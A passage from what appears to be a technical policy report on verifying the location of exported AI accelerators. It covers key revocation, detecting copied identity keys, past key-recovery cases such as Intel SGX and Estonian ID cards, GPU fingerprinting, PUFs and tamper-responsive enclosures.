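These inputs are illustrative. The table of breaks provides a rough check on them, with a median time to a lasting break of 4.8 years. Six of the eight products (75%) went three years without a lasting break, compared with the formula's predictions of 66% at k = 1 and 78% at k = 2. Only the Xbox One lasted more than eight years, while the formula predicts two or three of the eight products at k = 1 and one or two at k = 2. The data are therefore consistent with both values of k.

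The choice of m matters more than the choice of k. The table below shows the chance of lasting eight years under other medians.

| Median time to a break | Basis | Chance at k = 1 | Chance at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Median first serious break in the table | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 years | Close to the median lasting break | 33% | 17% |
| 12.3 years | A design as durable as the Xbox One | 64% | 75% |

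The first row applies if a firmware flaw exposes the identity key. An update would close the flaw but could not recover keys that owners had already copied, so the damage could be permanent. A manufacturer that takes as much care as Microsoft did might hope for the last row, but being optimistic about m also means assuming that nobody broke the Xbox One privately.

The formula can also account for time already survived. The H100 has gone about four years without a public break. If companies bought the last new ones in 2024 and run them for six years, the design has to last until 2030. With a median m of 5 years, the chance of lasting the remaining four is S(8)/S(4), which is 57% at k = 1 and 26% at k = 2. The four years without a public break are very weak evidence that m is higher than 5, because a design with a 5-year median would survive four years 57% of the time at k = 1 and 64% at k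 = 2.

A new product can use a design that attackers have already had years to study. The Tegra X1 was nearly three years old when its flaw became public in a one-year-old console. If Blackwell reuses most of the design of Hopper's Foundation Security Processor and the last Blackwell accelerators go on sale in 2027, they would retire in 2033, when the design would be 11 years old. Given that the design has lasted four years, its chance of reaching 2033 unbroken would be 38% at k = 1 and 5% at k = 2.

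## Revoking keys after one chip or a whole model is broken

Attackers will probably break the security of some accelerator designs while customers are still using them, so a verifier needs a way to revoke copied keys. Revoking one chip's key takes about a day once someone notices the theft. Revoking the keys of a whole model can take months, and most of the rejected chips would belong to honest owners.

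### Canceling a single key

A verifier can look up a certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the internet's standard way of asking whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate. Nvidia's status service has covered the H100's device certificates since 29 July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. A check on one accelerator goes like this:

1. The accelerator sends its certificates along with its signed reply to the challenge.
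2. The verifier sends Nvidia's service the certificate's serial number and two hashes that identify the authority that issued it.
3. The service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown", adds the time of the answer and the time by which a newer one will be available, and signs the whole reply.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the times, and accepts the accelerator only if the answer is "good".

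Under the OCSP standard, an answer of "good" means at a minimum that nobody has revoked a certificate with that serial number, so a copied key stays "good" until somebody reports it. "Unknown" means that the service has no information, perhaps because it doesn't recognize the issuer. "Revoked" can be permanent or temporary (a "hold"), according to Nexus, a seller of certificate software. Nvidia's verifier gives the reason for a revocation and adds a warning if the certificate is only on hold. A hold would suit a suspicious accelerator whose owner hasn't yet had a chance to explain.

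The example reply that Nvidia publishes is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that stored it could keep accepting a key for most of a day after Nvidia revoked it. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* discards stored replies when they expire, which limits the delay to that period. A verifier can get a current answer by putting a fresh random number in its query and checking that the signed reply contains it. But a day's delay matters little if the smuggler has already been using the key for a year.

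When Nvidia has revoked a GPU's certificates, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The user can ignore this advice because revocation doesn't switch an accelerator off. A revoked accelerator in Shenzhen would keep training models. But the license holder in Singapore would have to explain why its accelerator no longer passes the check, and an inspector could ask to see it.

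The government agency that runs the landmarks could also keep its own list of rejected chips. It would then not depend on Nvidia, which might be slow to reject hardware that a large customer has paid for.

Some list of this kind is necessary because the certificates may never expire. In Intel's (2026) sample attestation for a set of Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' certificates expire on 31 December 9999. If the certificates on real Blackwell chips have the same date, a verifier will trust a copied key until somebody revokes it or the algorithm is broken.

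### Noticing that someone has copied a key

A copied key produces the same signatures as the original, and copying it may leave no mark on the chip. Nvidia's device identity website has a page for reporting compromises (Nvidia, 2023), but a smuggler has no reason to use it. The verifier has to look for indirect signs of copying.

The most obvious sign of a copied key is one identity answering pings from two places. This would expose a thief who copied keys in a warehouse before delivery, because the buyer's accelerator would answer too. It is much less likely to expose an owner who copies the key, because the owner can make sure that only the computer in Singapore answers. The second location would show up only through a mistake, for example if a technician in Shenzhen connected the accelerator to one of Nvidia's online services.

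Mistakes become more likely as a smuggling ring grows. If each copied identity has a 1% chance per year of such a mistake, a ring with ten copies has a 90% chance of getting through a year without one. A ring with 1,000 copies should expect about ten mistakes a year, and has around a 1 in 20,000 chance of making none. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which favors the verifier, because a competent ring would block all its accelerators from the internet with the same firewall rule, and then either none of them would slip or many would at once.

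Odd timing is a weaker sign. An ordinary computer probably doesn't take exactly as long to sign a challenge as an accelerator's security processor does, and landmarks could learn the normal signing time for each model. But an impostor that signs too fast can wait before it replies, and internet delays vary by more than the difference in signing time. Timing would probably catch only a careless impostor, or one whose computer is slower than the chip.

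A seized accelerator can prove that someone copied its key, for example if customs officers in Hong Kong find an H100 whose identity answered a landmark from Singapore that morning. Seizures also help estimate how common copying is. If officers seize 20 accelerators and three of their identities are still answering elsewhere, the estimate is that about 15% of smuggled chips have a working copy, though with so few seizures the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The estimate is probably too low, because the smugglers who get caught tend to be less careful.

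The seized chip may also show how the thief got the key. Damage to the package suggests a laboratory attack that someone has to repeat on every unit. An intact chip is more worrying because it suggests that the thief exploited a firmware flaw or took measurements from outside the chip, and a ring could do either quickly to thousands of chips.

Inspections are the most dependable way to find copies, and an inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. If a share d of the accelerators is missing from a large site and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

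P = 1 − (1 − d)^n.

To have a 95% chance of detecting missing accelerators, the inspector needs to check 59 if 5% are missing, 299 if 1% are missing, and nearly 3,000 if only 0.1% are missing. The inspector must choose them at random, because an owner who picks the racks will pick full ones. The inspector should also connect each chosen accelerator to their own test computer. If the owner's server relays the challenge, it could answer with a copied key on behalf of another GPU in the rack.

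An ordinary attestation failure is poor evidence of theft. Nvidia sometimes repairs a Hopper GPU by programming fuses that permanently disable a faulty memory channel. The GPU works normally afterwards, but the fuses change the measurements that the verifier checks, so a repaired GPU with older drivers fails attestation. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that these failures are not a security vulnerability. Treating every failure as a sign of smuggling would have meant falsely accusing the owners of these GPUs.

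### When the status service doesn't answer

A verifier also needs a rule for when it can't get a certificate's status. Nvidia's attestation service has different error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown one, and a failure to reach the status service, so the verifier can at least tell these cases apart.

Confidential computing systems usually refuse to issue proof when they can't complete a check. For example, Intel's attestation service, which checks processors and GPUs together, returns an error and issues no proof if Nvidia's service is slow or down. Intel's service can instead check the GPU evidence with a verifier it runs locally, but that verifier still needs Nvidia's certificate status data. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores the status data locally. Someone still has to keep bringing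 in newer data, because the stored data goes out of date.

When the revocation service is down, refusing a machine makes sense if a customer is about to send it a secret, because nobody can take the secret back. A location check is less urgent. The landmark can record the accelerator's signed reply and how long it took, then look up the certificate when the service comes back. If the certificate has been revoked, the verifier can discard the reply then. An outage of a few days therefore does little harm, and failing every accelerator during one would produce thousands of false alarms.

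How soon a revocation takes effect also depends on who requests the chip's status. If the landmark asks Nvidia directly, the accelerator's owner cannot interfere with the query. In some designs, the device fetches its own signed status reply and presents it to the verifier, which saves the verifier a query. An owner who knew a revocation was coming could then keep presenting the last "good" reply until it expired, gaining up to a day with 24-hour replies or up to a month with monthly ones.

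A lasting outage could occur if the manufacturer stopped running the service for an old model, or if a government ordered it to stop serving a country. The verifier would then need its own copy of the list of revoked chips, and could update it only from seizures and inspections.

### What a class break does to the proof

Suppose someone finds a way to extract the identity key from any chip of one model. Suppose also that companies abroad hold 500,000 licensed accelerators of this model and that smugglers have moved 5,000 of them to China. Revoking the keys of the whole model would reject the 495,000 accelerators that were not smuggled, 99 for every smuggled one. Revoking no keys would let every smuggled accelerator whose key the smugglers had copied pass verification.

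How much a successful ping is still worth depends on how many smugglers can use the attack. Let q be the share of smuggled accelerators with a working copy of their key. If honest accelerators always pass the check and smuggled ones pass only with a copy, then

odds that a passing accelerator is smuggled = odds before the ping × q.

In the example, the odds before the ping are 1 to 99. If q is 0.2, only 1,000 smuggled accelerators pass, and the odds fall to 1 to 495. If q is 1, all 5,000 pass and the odds stay at 1 to 99, so the verifier learns nothing from the ping.

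Publishing a class break therefore doesn't have to make the proof worthless immediately. If the attack needs a laboratory, q might start small and rise as equipment gets cheaper. Meanwhile, the verifier could keep pinging but give the answers less weight, and send inspectors first to owners it suspects for other reasons. Seizures give a rough estimate of q. If the verifier doesn't know about the break, though, it will keep treating q as zero.

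### Giving new keys to chips already sold

The cheapest repair is an update that fixes the flaw and gives every chip a new key. Some designs can do this because they derive their signing keys partly from the firmware version. Intel, Estonia and Google have replaced keys on a large scale, but Yubico, whose security keys were the target of the EUCLEAK attack, could not. The table compares these cases.

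| Case | Devices affected | What replaced the broken keys | Time taken | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, from 2018 | Millions of processors | New attestation keys after an update | About 52 days before half of motherboard product lines had an update, measured over six flaws | Install the update |
| Estonian identity cards, 2017 | About 760,000 cards | New keys of a different type on the same cards | Two months until the old certificates stopped working, seven until the deadline for renewal | Update the card at home or at a service point |
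| Android attestation keys | Up to about 100,000 phones for each shared key | Separate, short-lived certificates on newer phones | Several years | Buy a newer phone |
| YubiKey 5, 2024 | Every unit with firmware older than version 5.7 | Nothing on units already sold | No repair possible | Buy a new key |

Intel had a way to replace leaked attestation keys before it needed one. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016) describes a provisioning key in each processor that is separate from the key that signs attestations. The processor uses the provisioning key to authenticate to an Intel server and then registers a new attestation key. If an attestation key leaks, Intel can fix the flaw that exposed it, let the processor register a new key, and stop accepting the old one.

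*Foreshadow*, the 2018 attack on SGX, used only software to extract the attestation keys, and its discoverers forged attestations with them. Intel could not simply revoke the keys of the machines the researchers had used, because SGX at the time protected privacy by hiding which processor had signed an attestation. Schneier pointed out in *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX* that a single compromised machine could therefore undermine trust in all of them. Intel had to replace the keys on every affected processor.

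Two years later, after an attack called SGAxe, The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel would again have to invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed. SGAxe exploited a flaw for which Intel had sent computer makers a fix five months earlier.

Most of the delay came from getting updates onto machines. SGX doesn't trust the operating system, so the fix has to arrive in the motherboard's startup software, and each motherboard maker has to test it for each product. In *SoK*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues tracked six motherboard makers through six serious SGX flaws to get the 52-day figure in the table, which is the time until an update was available. Users then had to install it themselves, and the researchers suspected that many never did.

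A verifier that rejects old versions on the first day would therefore lock out many honest users, so Intel recommends a grace period, which can grow very long. Intel planned to enforce one set of 2022 fixes from 19 July, but some products had problems with the update. It postponed enforcement, aiming to start no later than 18 April 2023, nine months after the original date. Even after patching, operators have to fetch new certificates for their machines and refresh any stored copies, as Intel reminded them in a later round of fixes.

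Van Schaik and colleagues showed what attackers can do during such a delay. They joined a server with an unpatched type of processor to Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, and extracted a secret that all the network's machines shared. With it they could decrypt the private data of every program on the network. The network's currency had a market value of $150 million.

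Their other target was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date, because rejecting them would have shut out paying customers. The researchers took attestation keys from such a machine and used them to get the keys that decrypt the films. PowerDVD is the SGX case closest to location verification, since the protection is meant to stop the machine's owner. An owner who wanted to copy films had no reason to install the available update.

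Nvidia could insist on updates more easily, because it can revoke the certificate behind the reference file for any version of its driver or firmware. According to its troubleshooting guide, the user must then switch to a version that Nvidia hasn't revoked. An update that took months on PCs might also take only weeks on accelerators, because they sit in a few thousand professionally run data centers, whereas SGX processors were spread over millions of home computers and servers.

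A forced update doesn't help if the owner copied the identity key before installing the update, because the owner can use the copy to attest to any firmware version. A hostile owner who learns about a flaw when its fix is announced has the whole grace period to exploit the flaw.

Intel also limits how long it does this work. According to Intel, once it stops servicing a processor, the next recovery ends positive attestation results for that product. The same policy for accelerators would give every model a date after which it is no longer trusted. That would suit a verifier but be hard on honest owners who still run old hardware, as many apparently intend to.

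### Estonia's identity cards and Android's shared keys

On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the Estonian authorities that hundreds of thousands of the country's identity cards contained weak keys. Infineon's software had generated the cards' RSA keys with a flaw, later called ROCA, that let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one. The researchers estimated this would cost at most tens of thousands of dollars in computing time per card. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts, log in to their banks and vote, so a forger could have done a lot of damage.

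The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September and restricted access to the directory of public keys, because an attacker would have needed those keys. On 3 November it suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to replace their keys. The chip could make elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw didn't affect, and a separate management key on the card let the update server recognize a genuine card.

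This recovery worked well because the cards held a second secret that the flaw had not exposed. Their owners also wanted the update, since a suspended card couldn't be used for banking. An accelerator with a broken identity key might have no second secret, and a smuggler loses nothing by leaving the real chip unrepaired while the copy answers pings. If someone found a way to calculate private identity keys from public ones, as a quantum computer could, the same method would work for honest accelerator owners, provided their chips held a secret the attacker couldn't calculate.

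Android phones have also used attestation keys for years to prove to apps that a phone is genuine and runs approved software. To protect privacy, Google's rules suggested that manufacturers share one key among about 100,000 phones of a model. Some of these keys leaked, and people who had modified their phones used them to pass the checks of banking and payment apps. Google can revoke a leaked key quickly by adding it to a public list that app developers can check. But revoking a key also affects the other phones that share it, and people who modify phones have kept finding more leaked keys.

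Google noticed many of the leaks because people posted the keys online, but a smuggling ring would keep its keys secret. Google's longer-term fix was to stop relying on factory-installed keys that many phones shared. Newer phones generate their own keys, and Google's servers issue short-lived certificates for them, so Google can cut off a suspicious phone by not renewing its certificate. This design would also help with accelerators, since one stolen key would affect only one chip and the verifier could withhold the next certificate. But the manufacturer would still have to know which chip to refuse, and an owner who had extracted the chip's underlying secret could request renewals in its name.

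### Inspecting, changing the method or replacing the hardware

If attackers can read the identity keys of every chip of a model, no update restores trust in chips whose owners may already have copied the keys. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on Intel's processors, raises this problem. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod asked what to do about second-hand processors whose keys somebody might have copied months or years before installation, and whether a physical audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough. The question had no replies.

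An audit followed by a seal could be enough to verify location, because the verifier only needs to know that the chip is still there. After an audit alone, an owner who had already copied the key could ship the chip away the next day, and the copy would keep answering the verifier. Each inspection therefore gives less assurance as the weeks pass, unless the inspector leaves a tamper-evident seal on the rack or a camera in the room. Nuclear inspectors use both to track material between visits.

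The workload is large but not unreasonable. Suppose the 500,000 accelerators in the earlier example are in 500 data centers, and inspectors check 300 at each, which gives a 95% chance of detecting that 1% are missing. At five minutes per check, one round of 150,000 checks would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year, plus travel. Four rounds a year would need nearly 30 people. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require ten more employees for all its duties. The inspectors would also need permission to enter data centers in other countries, which is probably harder to get than the staff.

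The verifier could also rely on evidence from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six layers of checks, of which security features in the chip are only one. Two others use external devices to monitor network traffic or measurements such as power use, and inspectors could add some of these devices to existing hardware, including chips with broken security. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper is about verifying how states use thousands of chips, but a power meter or a technician could also reveal that half of a data center's accelerators are missing.

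These alternatives aren't ready to take over. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical layers, on and off the chip, until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Some designs might also identify a chip by its hardware fingerprint, a manufacturing difference that doesn't depend on a stored key.

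The last resort is to replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that making the on-chip layer trustworthy could mean replacing up to millions of insecure AI chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, a million chips would cost $25 billion, not counting installation and lost computing time. Neither the owners nor the manufacturer would volunteer to pay for this.

Replacement would also come late. In the worked example of service life, a manufacturer freezes a chip's design two years before it goes on sale. If a break becomes public in a model's third year on the market and the fix requires new silicon, the repaired version might arrive in the fifth year, when the oldest units have one year left of a six-year life. By then it would probably be cheaper to let the old units reach the end of their service life and require something better for new exports.

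Yubico's experience was similar on a smaller scale. After EUCLEAK, the company could offer owners of existing keys only advice and newer products. It had already replaced Infineon's signing code with its own in firmware 5.7, which reached the market in spring 2024. In 2017, after ROCA, it had replaced affected YubiKeys for free, which is manageable for a $50 device but not for a data center.

Most YubiKey owners could reasonably keep the old device, because an attacker would have to steal it and take it apart. But the same flaw could expose an attestation key that proves a device is a real YubiKey. At companies that accept only approved models of security key, a dishonest employee could use the attestation key to pass off a fake as genuine. A verifier of AI chips is in the same position as these companies, because the chip's holder may be the one trying to cheat.

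### When thieves rob the manufacturer

A thief can also get keys from the manufacturer without touching a chip. Nvidia learned of the Lapsus$ break-in on 23 February 2022, according to the statement in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). The hackers threatened to publish everything they had stolen unless the company made its graphics drivers open source by 4 March. Malware signed with the leaked certificates appeared within days, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), and some of it gave attackers remote control of a victim's computer.

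An expiry date protects only if the verifier enforces it. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* gives expiry dates of 2014 and 2018 for the two stolen certificates. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate unless a timestamp proves that the signature was made before the certificate expired. But it makes an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that old drivers keep working, and both of Nvidia's fell under it.

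Somebody also had to notice the misuse before anyone could revoke the certificates. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* explains that Microsoft acts when someone finds and reports malware, and doesn't search through the millions of old drivers. In Nvidia's case, people noticed quickly because the hackers had announced the theft and security companies collect and share malware samples. A thief who stole the key of a factory's certificate authority and used it to certify accelerators that don't exist might send the forged certificates only to the landmarks. Nobody else would see them, so the landmarks would have to detect the forgery themselves by checking each public key against the manufacturer's registry.

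If Nvidia discovered such a theft, it could revoke the authority. That would also invalidate the certificates of every genuine accelerator the factory had certified, but this time Nvidia could fix the problem without the owners' help, because the genuine chips' identity keys would still be secret. If Nvidia had kept an accurate list of the public keys the factory put into real chips, it could sign new certificates for those keys with a clean authority and publish them. A smuggler could not block this by refusing an update, because nothing on the accelerator changes.

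This recovery works only if the thief took nothing but the authority's key. If the factory also kept copies of the chips' private keys and the thief took those, a new certificate would authenticate both the genuine accelerator and a copy that uses its key.

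## Protections that do not rest on a stored key, and how they age

Because a copied key defeats location verification, some researchers want to recognize an accelerator by physical details that its owner can't copy to another machine. Others would keep the key but seal the chip in an enclosure that reveals a break-in or destroys the key in response. Both approaches depend on measuring hardware that changes as it wears.

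### Recognizing a chip by its manufacturing differences

No two chips of the same model are exactly alike, and a program can measure some of the differences. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to use such a hardware fingerprint in place of the signature in a ping. Their scheme works like this:

1. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the fingerprint program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and records the result for each seed.
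2. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip a seed that it has never sent before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with the one on record for that chip and seed.
5. The server also checks that the reply arrived in the expected time, because a chip that has moved farther away will answer later.

Like the random challenge in an ordinary ping, a new seed each time stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

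The program makes the GPU's many processors race each other. In each round they all try to add one to a shared counter, and each notes the number it found there, which shows its place in the queue. Small manufacturing differences affect the order, so it varies from chip to chip. The seed decides which thread (a single strand of work) each processor enters in the race and how long that thread waits first. After many rounds, the numbers from all the processors form one long list, the fingerprint. The distance between two fingerprints A and B is the sum of the differences between their entries:

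D(A, B) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + …

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of each ten runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks. The closest fingerprint on record belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

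This is a good result for a first attempt, but a verifier would need a much lower error rate. If 500,000 accelerators were each tested once a week and 1.2% failed, 6,000 genuine chips would fail every week. Retesting those chips would reduce the number to 72 if failures were independent, but they may not be, because some chips could be noisier than others. The verifier would also have to decide how large a distance from the chip's own record to accept, instead of just picking the closest of 24 records, and a generous limit would make it easier for a similar chip to pass.

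Happel works for TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong. TamperSec benefits if customers doubt that on-chip keys are safe, although the fingerprint scheme doesn't need an enclosure.

### Timing a reply that takes three seconds

A chip can sign a challenge so quickly that a landmark can ignore the delay, but one run of the fingerprint program takes about 2.9 seconds. Under the formula for signed replies, a 2,900 ms answer places the chip within 290,000 km, about three quarters of the way to the Moon. The server therefore has to subtract the time the program should take. If T is the time until the reply arrives and c is the expected running time, both in milliseconds, the estimated distance is

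d = 100 × (T − c) kilometers.

With an ordinary ping, an owner can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. Subtracting c gives up this property, which is the ping's main strength. If the program finishes 10 ms early, the chip looks 1,000 km nearer than it is. The detour from Singapore to Shenzhen adds about 26 ms, or 0.9% of the running time, so a chip in Shenzhen that ran the program 1% faster than expected would still appear to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might optimize the program or overclock the chip (run it above its rated speed), and 1% is a small gain for either.

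Random variation in the running time also matters. If the times follow a bell curve around c, their standard deviation, including variation from internet delays, must be at most about 5.5 ms, or 0.2% of the run, for the verifier to catch 95% of chips in Shenzhen while falsely flagging only one honest chip in 1,000. Tee and Happel don't give a figure for this variation. Averaging several checks would reduce it, but would not expose an owner whose chip is always 1% fast.

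A faster program would make a detour much harder to hide. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could tell visitors' computers apart by differences in their GPUs. One prototype took 150 ms and identified the right machine among ten identical desktop PCs 98% of the time. A 26 ms detour would add 17% to that run time.

The server could also split the 2.9 seconds into ten rounds and send each seed only after the previous answer arrives. Relaying the challenge would then take ten round trips to Shenzhen, adding 260 ms, while running 1% faster would still save only 29 ms. Tee and Happel don't test this, and a 0.29-second round may be too short to identify a chip reliably.

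### A supply of challenges that runs out

Each check uses up a seed, so weekly checks over six years need 52 × 6 = 312 seeds per chip. Recording each seed eight times, as in the test, requires running the program on every chip for about two hours before sale, which costs about $5 at the H100 rental price of March 2026. One check a minute would be impractical, because it would take 3.2 million seeds, and recording each just once would occupy the chip for more than 100 days.

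The number of seeds also sets in advance how long the protection can last. An accelerator that ran for nine years would need 468, and retries or split rounds would use them up faster. Once the seeds run out, the server can't just ask the chip to answer new ones, because a dishonest owner could have a different GPU answer and so register that GPU in the chip's place. An inspector would have to be present when the new answers were collected.

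The chip no longer needs a secret key, but the server's operator would have to keep the list of seeds secret for as long as the last chip is in use. An owner who got the seeds early could run all 312 in about 15 minutes, save the answers and ship the chip. The operator would also need either a separate list for every chip or a way to test all chips at the same moment. If chips shared seeds and took the test on different days, an owner could run the seed sent to one chip on all the others.

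### Whether the fingerprint lasts

Tee and Happel say they still need to test many more GPUs and seeds, establish that fingerprints stay stable throughout a chip's life, and show that nobody can compute the answer without the chip.

Older experiments by Laor and colleagues give some reason for concern about stability. When they swapped the processors of two PCs, the fingerprint moved with the processor, so it came from the hardware. But when they trained their system on a group of PCs and then restarted them, it identified only 50.3% correctly. Some PCs kept the same fingerprint, while the fingerprints of others changed with every restart. A browser update reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 60%. They found no effect from temperature between 26.4 and 37 °C, but a busy accelerator runs much hotter.

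Those experiments used desktop graphics through a web browser. Tee and Happel's program runs on the GPU more directly and may give steadier results, but a driver update could affect it much as the browser update affected those experiments. That would be a problem because verifiers want owners to install updates. Tee and Happel suggest modeling such changes or recording each chip under a range of conditions. Recording at five temperatures would take ten hours per chip instead of two, and nobody can record in advance how a chip will behave after six years of heavy use.

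Simulation is probably the harder problem. An owner can run the program on their own chip nearly 900,000 times in a month and could use the results to train a model that predicts the chip's answers. The model would also have to answer on time. Tee and Happel expect that establishing security would take several rounds of attack and improvement, and that chip makers' inside knowledge would help.

Another proposal is to develop many different fingerprint programs, so that an owner who has defeated all the known ones could still be caught by a new one. However, the verifier can only use a program if it already has the chip's answers. Developers would have to write the reserve programs and run them on every chip before sale, then keep them secret for years. Even then, an owner could try to defeat a program recorded in 2027 with the simulation tools available in 2033.

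### Keys that come from the silicon

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, also uses manufacturing differences, but usually to produce a key. The common SRAM type uses a chip's fast on-chip memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny imbalances between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip, so the chip can derive its key from the pattern at startup instead of storing it in fuses. A few cells settle differently at some startups, but designers can add error correction that tolerates up to 25% wrong bits.

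The pattern drifts as transistors age. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (Wang, Selimis and colleagues, 2020) reports about 175 million readings from 16 Arduino boards, small hobbyist computers, that were switched on and off for two years. The average share of bits that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. If errors kept growing by the same percentage each month, they would reach about 5% after eight years. An earlier test by Roel Maes, a coauthor of that paper, and others used harsh conditions to speed up aging. Errors in that test started at 5.3% and grew faster. At that rate, they would reach about 18% in eight years, which error correction can still handle.

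Wang and colleagues worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells this technology, and their boards ran at room temperature for less than four seconds at a time, whereas an accelerator stays hot for weeks. But short tests at high temperature are also encouraging. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017), 48 hours at 80 °C, equivalent to about 22 days of normal use, affected only a small fraction of cells. PUFs that use DRAM, a computer's main type of memory, held up better than expected under accelerated aging in *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2018).

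Drift is therefore probably a smaller weakness of a PUF than exposure of the key during use. A PUF mainly protects the key while the chip is off. The chip still has to assemble the key whenever it signs something, and an attacker may be able to read it then. The EUCLEAK attack on security keys worked by measuring a chip's emissions while it signed, and a key derived from a PUF would be no safer from this attack.

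Attackers can also sometimes copy or approximate SRAM patterns by measuring them closely, as Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security warned in a talk that SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarizes. A real chip's fingerprint drifts over time, and he proposes that an AI model could learn to distinguish this drift from a copy's output. This would be a useful extra check, though a forger who knew about it would try to imitate the drift.

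### Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

Engineers can also try to physically keep the owner away from the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a second, open-source processor. That processor can verify claims about how the chip is used and roughly where it is. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the system wipes the signing key. It can also be set to destroy the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

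*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report, compares this with a simpler tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of a break-in to anyone who examines it later. The report considers the simpler enclosure sufficient for verification, because an owner could not tamper with many devices undetected. This assumes that somebody examines the devices. If the only check is a ping, a smuggler can break the seal, copy the key and never show anyone the damage. Remote location verification therefore needs an enclosure that destroys the key before the smuggler reaches it.

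A physically unclonable function (PUF) can be built into the enclosure wall. The wall contains a fine conductive mesh, and the chip derives its key from the mesh's electrical properties, so a hole in the wall changes the key. The PUF needs no battery, but measuring the mesh may take seconds, and some attacks are faster. Sensors that monitor the mesh continuously can respond in milliseconds but need constant power.

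Sealed cryptographic devices have existed for decades. Together, IBM and Private Machines sell four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device was broken. Petrie and Aarne still think that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

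An accelerator is also much harder to seal because it gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air or coolant has to carry that heat out through the wall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work for this reason. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and thought developers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. A retrofitted chip would need a new key created inside the sealed enclosure, because its owner might already have copied the old one.

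### Batteries, repairs and false triggers

The enclosure's sensors have to keep working while an accelerator sits in a crate or a warehouse, so they need a battery. A 1,000 mAh battery would power sensors that draw 10 microamps for about 11 years, but sensors that draw 50 microamps for only a little over two. These currents are illustrative, and the rack would supply the power during normal use. The designer has to decide what happens when the battery is empty. If an empty battery triggers the same response as an attack, an honest owner who stores spare accelerators too long will find them disabled, but if it doesn't, a smuggler can wait until the sensors stop.

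Repairs are a bigger problem for enclosures that hold many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne note that large enclosures are faster to design and deploy, since they don't have to fit one chip closely, but that it would be safest never to open them again. The table shows how likely an enclosure is to go six years without an accelerator failing. It uses the annual failure rates from the Delta supercomputer, 0.82% as measured for the H100 and 3% as a plausible upper limit.

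| Accelerators in the enclosure | No failures in six years at 0.82% a year | No failures in six years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83% |
| 8 | 67% | 23% |
| 72 (one large Nvidia rack) | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. At the lower failure rate, an enclosure would need about seven spares, or roughly 10% more hardware, to have a 95% chance of keeping 72 accelerators working for six years. They guess that a 5% increase in cost would be a significant burden even when regulations require the system, so 10% would be a heavy one. A cheaper option is to let the rack run with fewer accelerators as some fail, since only three or four of the 72 would be likely to do so.

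An enclosure that destroys chips must also almost never trigger by mistake. If 0.1% of 500,000 individually sealed accelerators triggered falsely each year, their owners would lose 500, worth $12.5 million at $25,000 each. Owners might tolerate that, since about eight times as many would fail anyway at the H100 rate. But if one enclosure held 72 accelerators, a false trigger would destroy $1.8 million of hardware at once. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal would only require an inspection.

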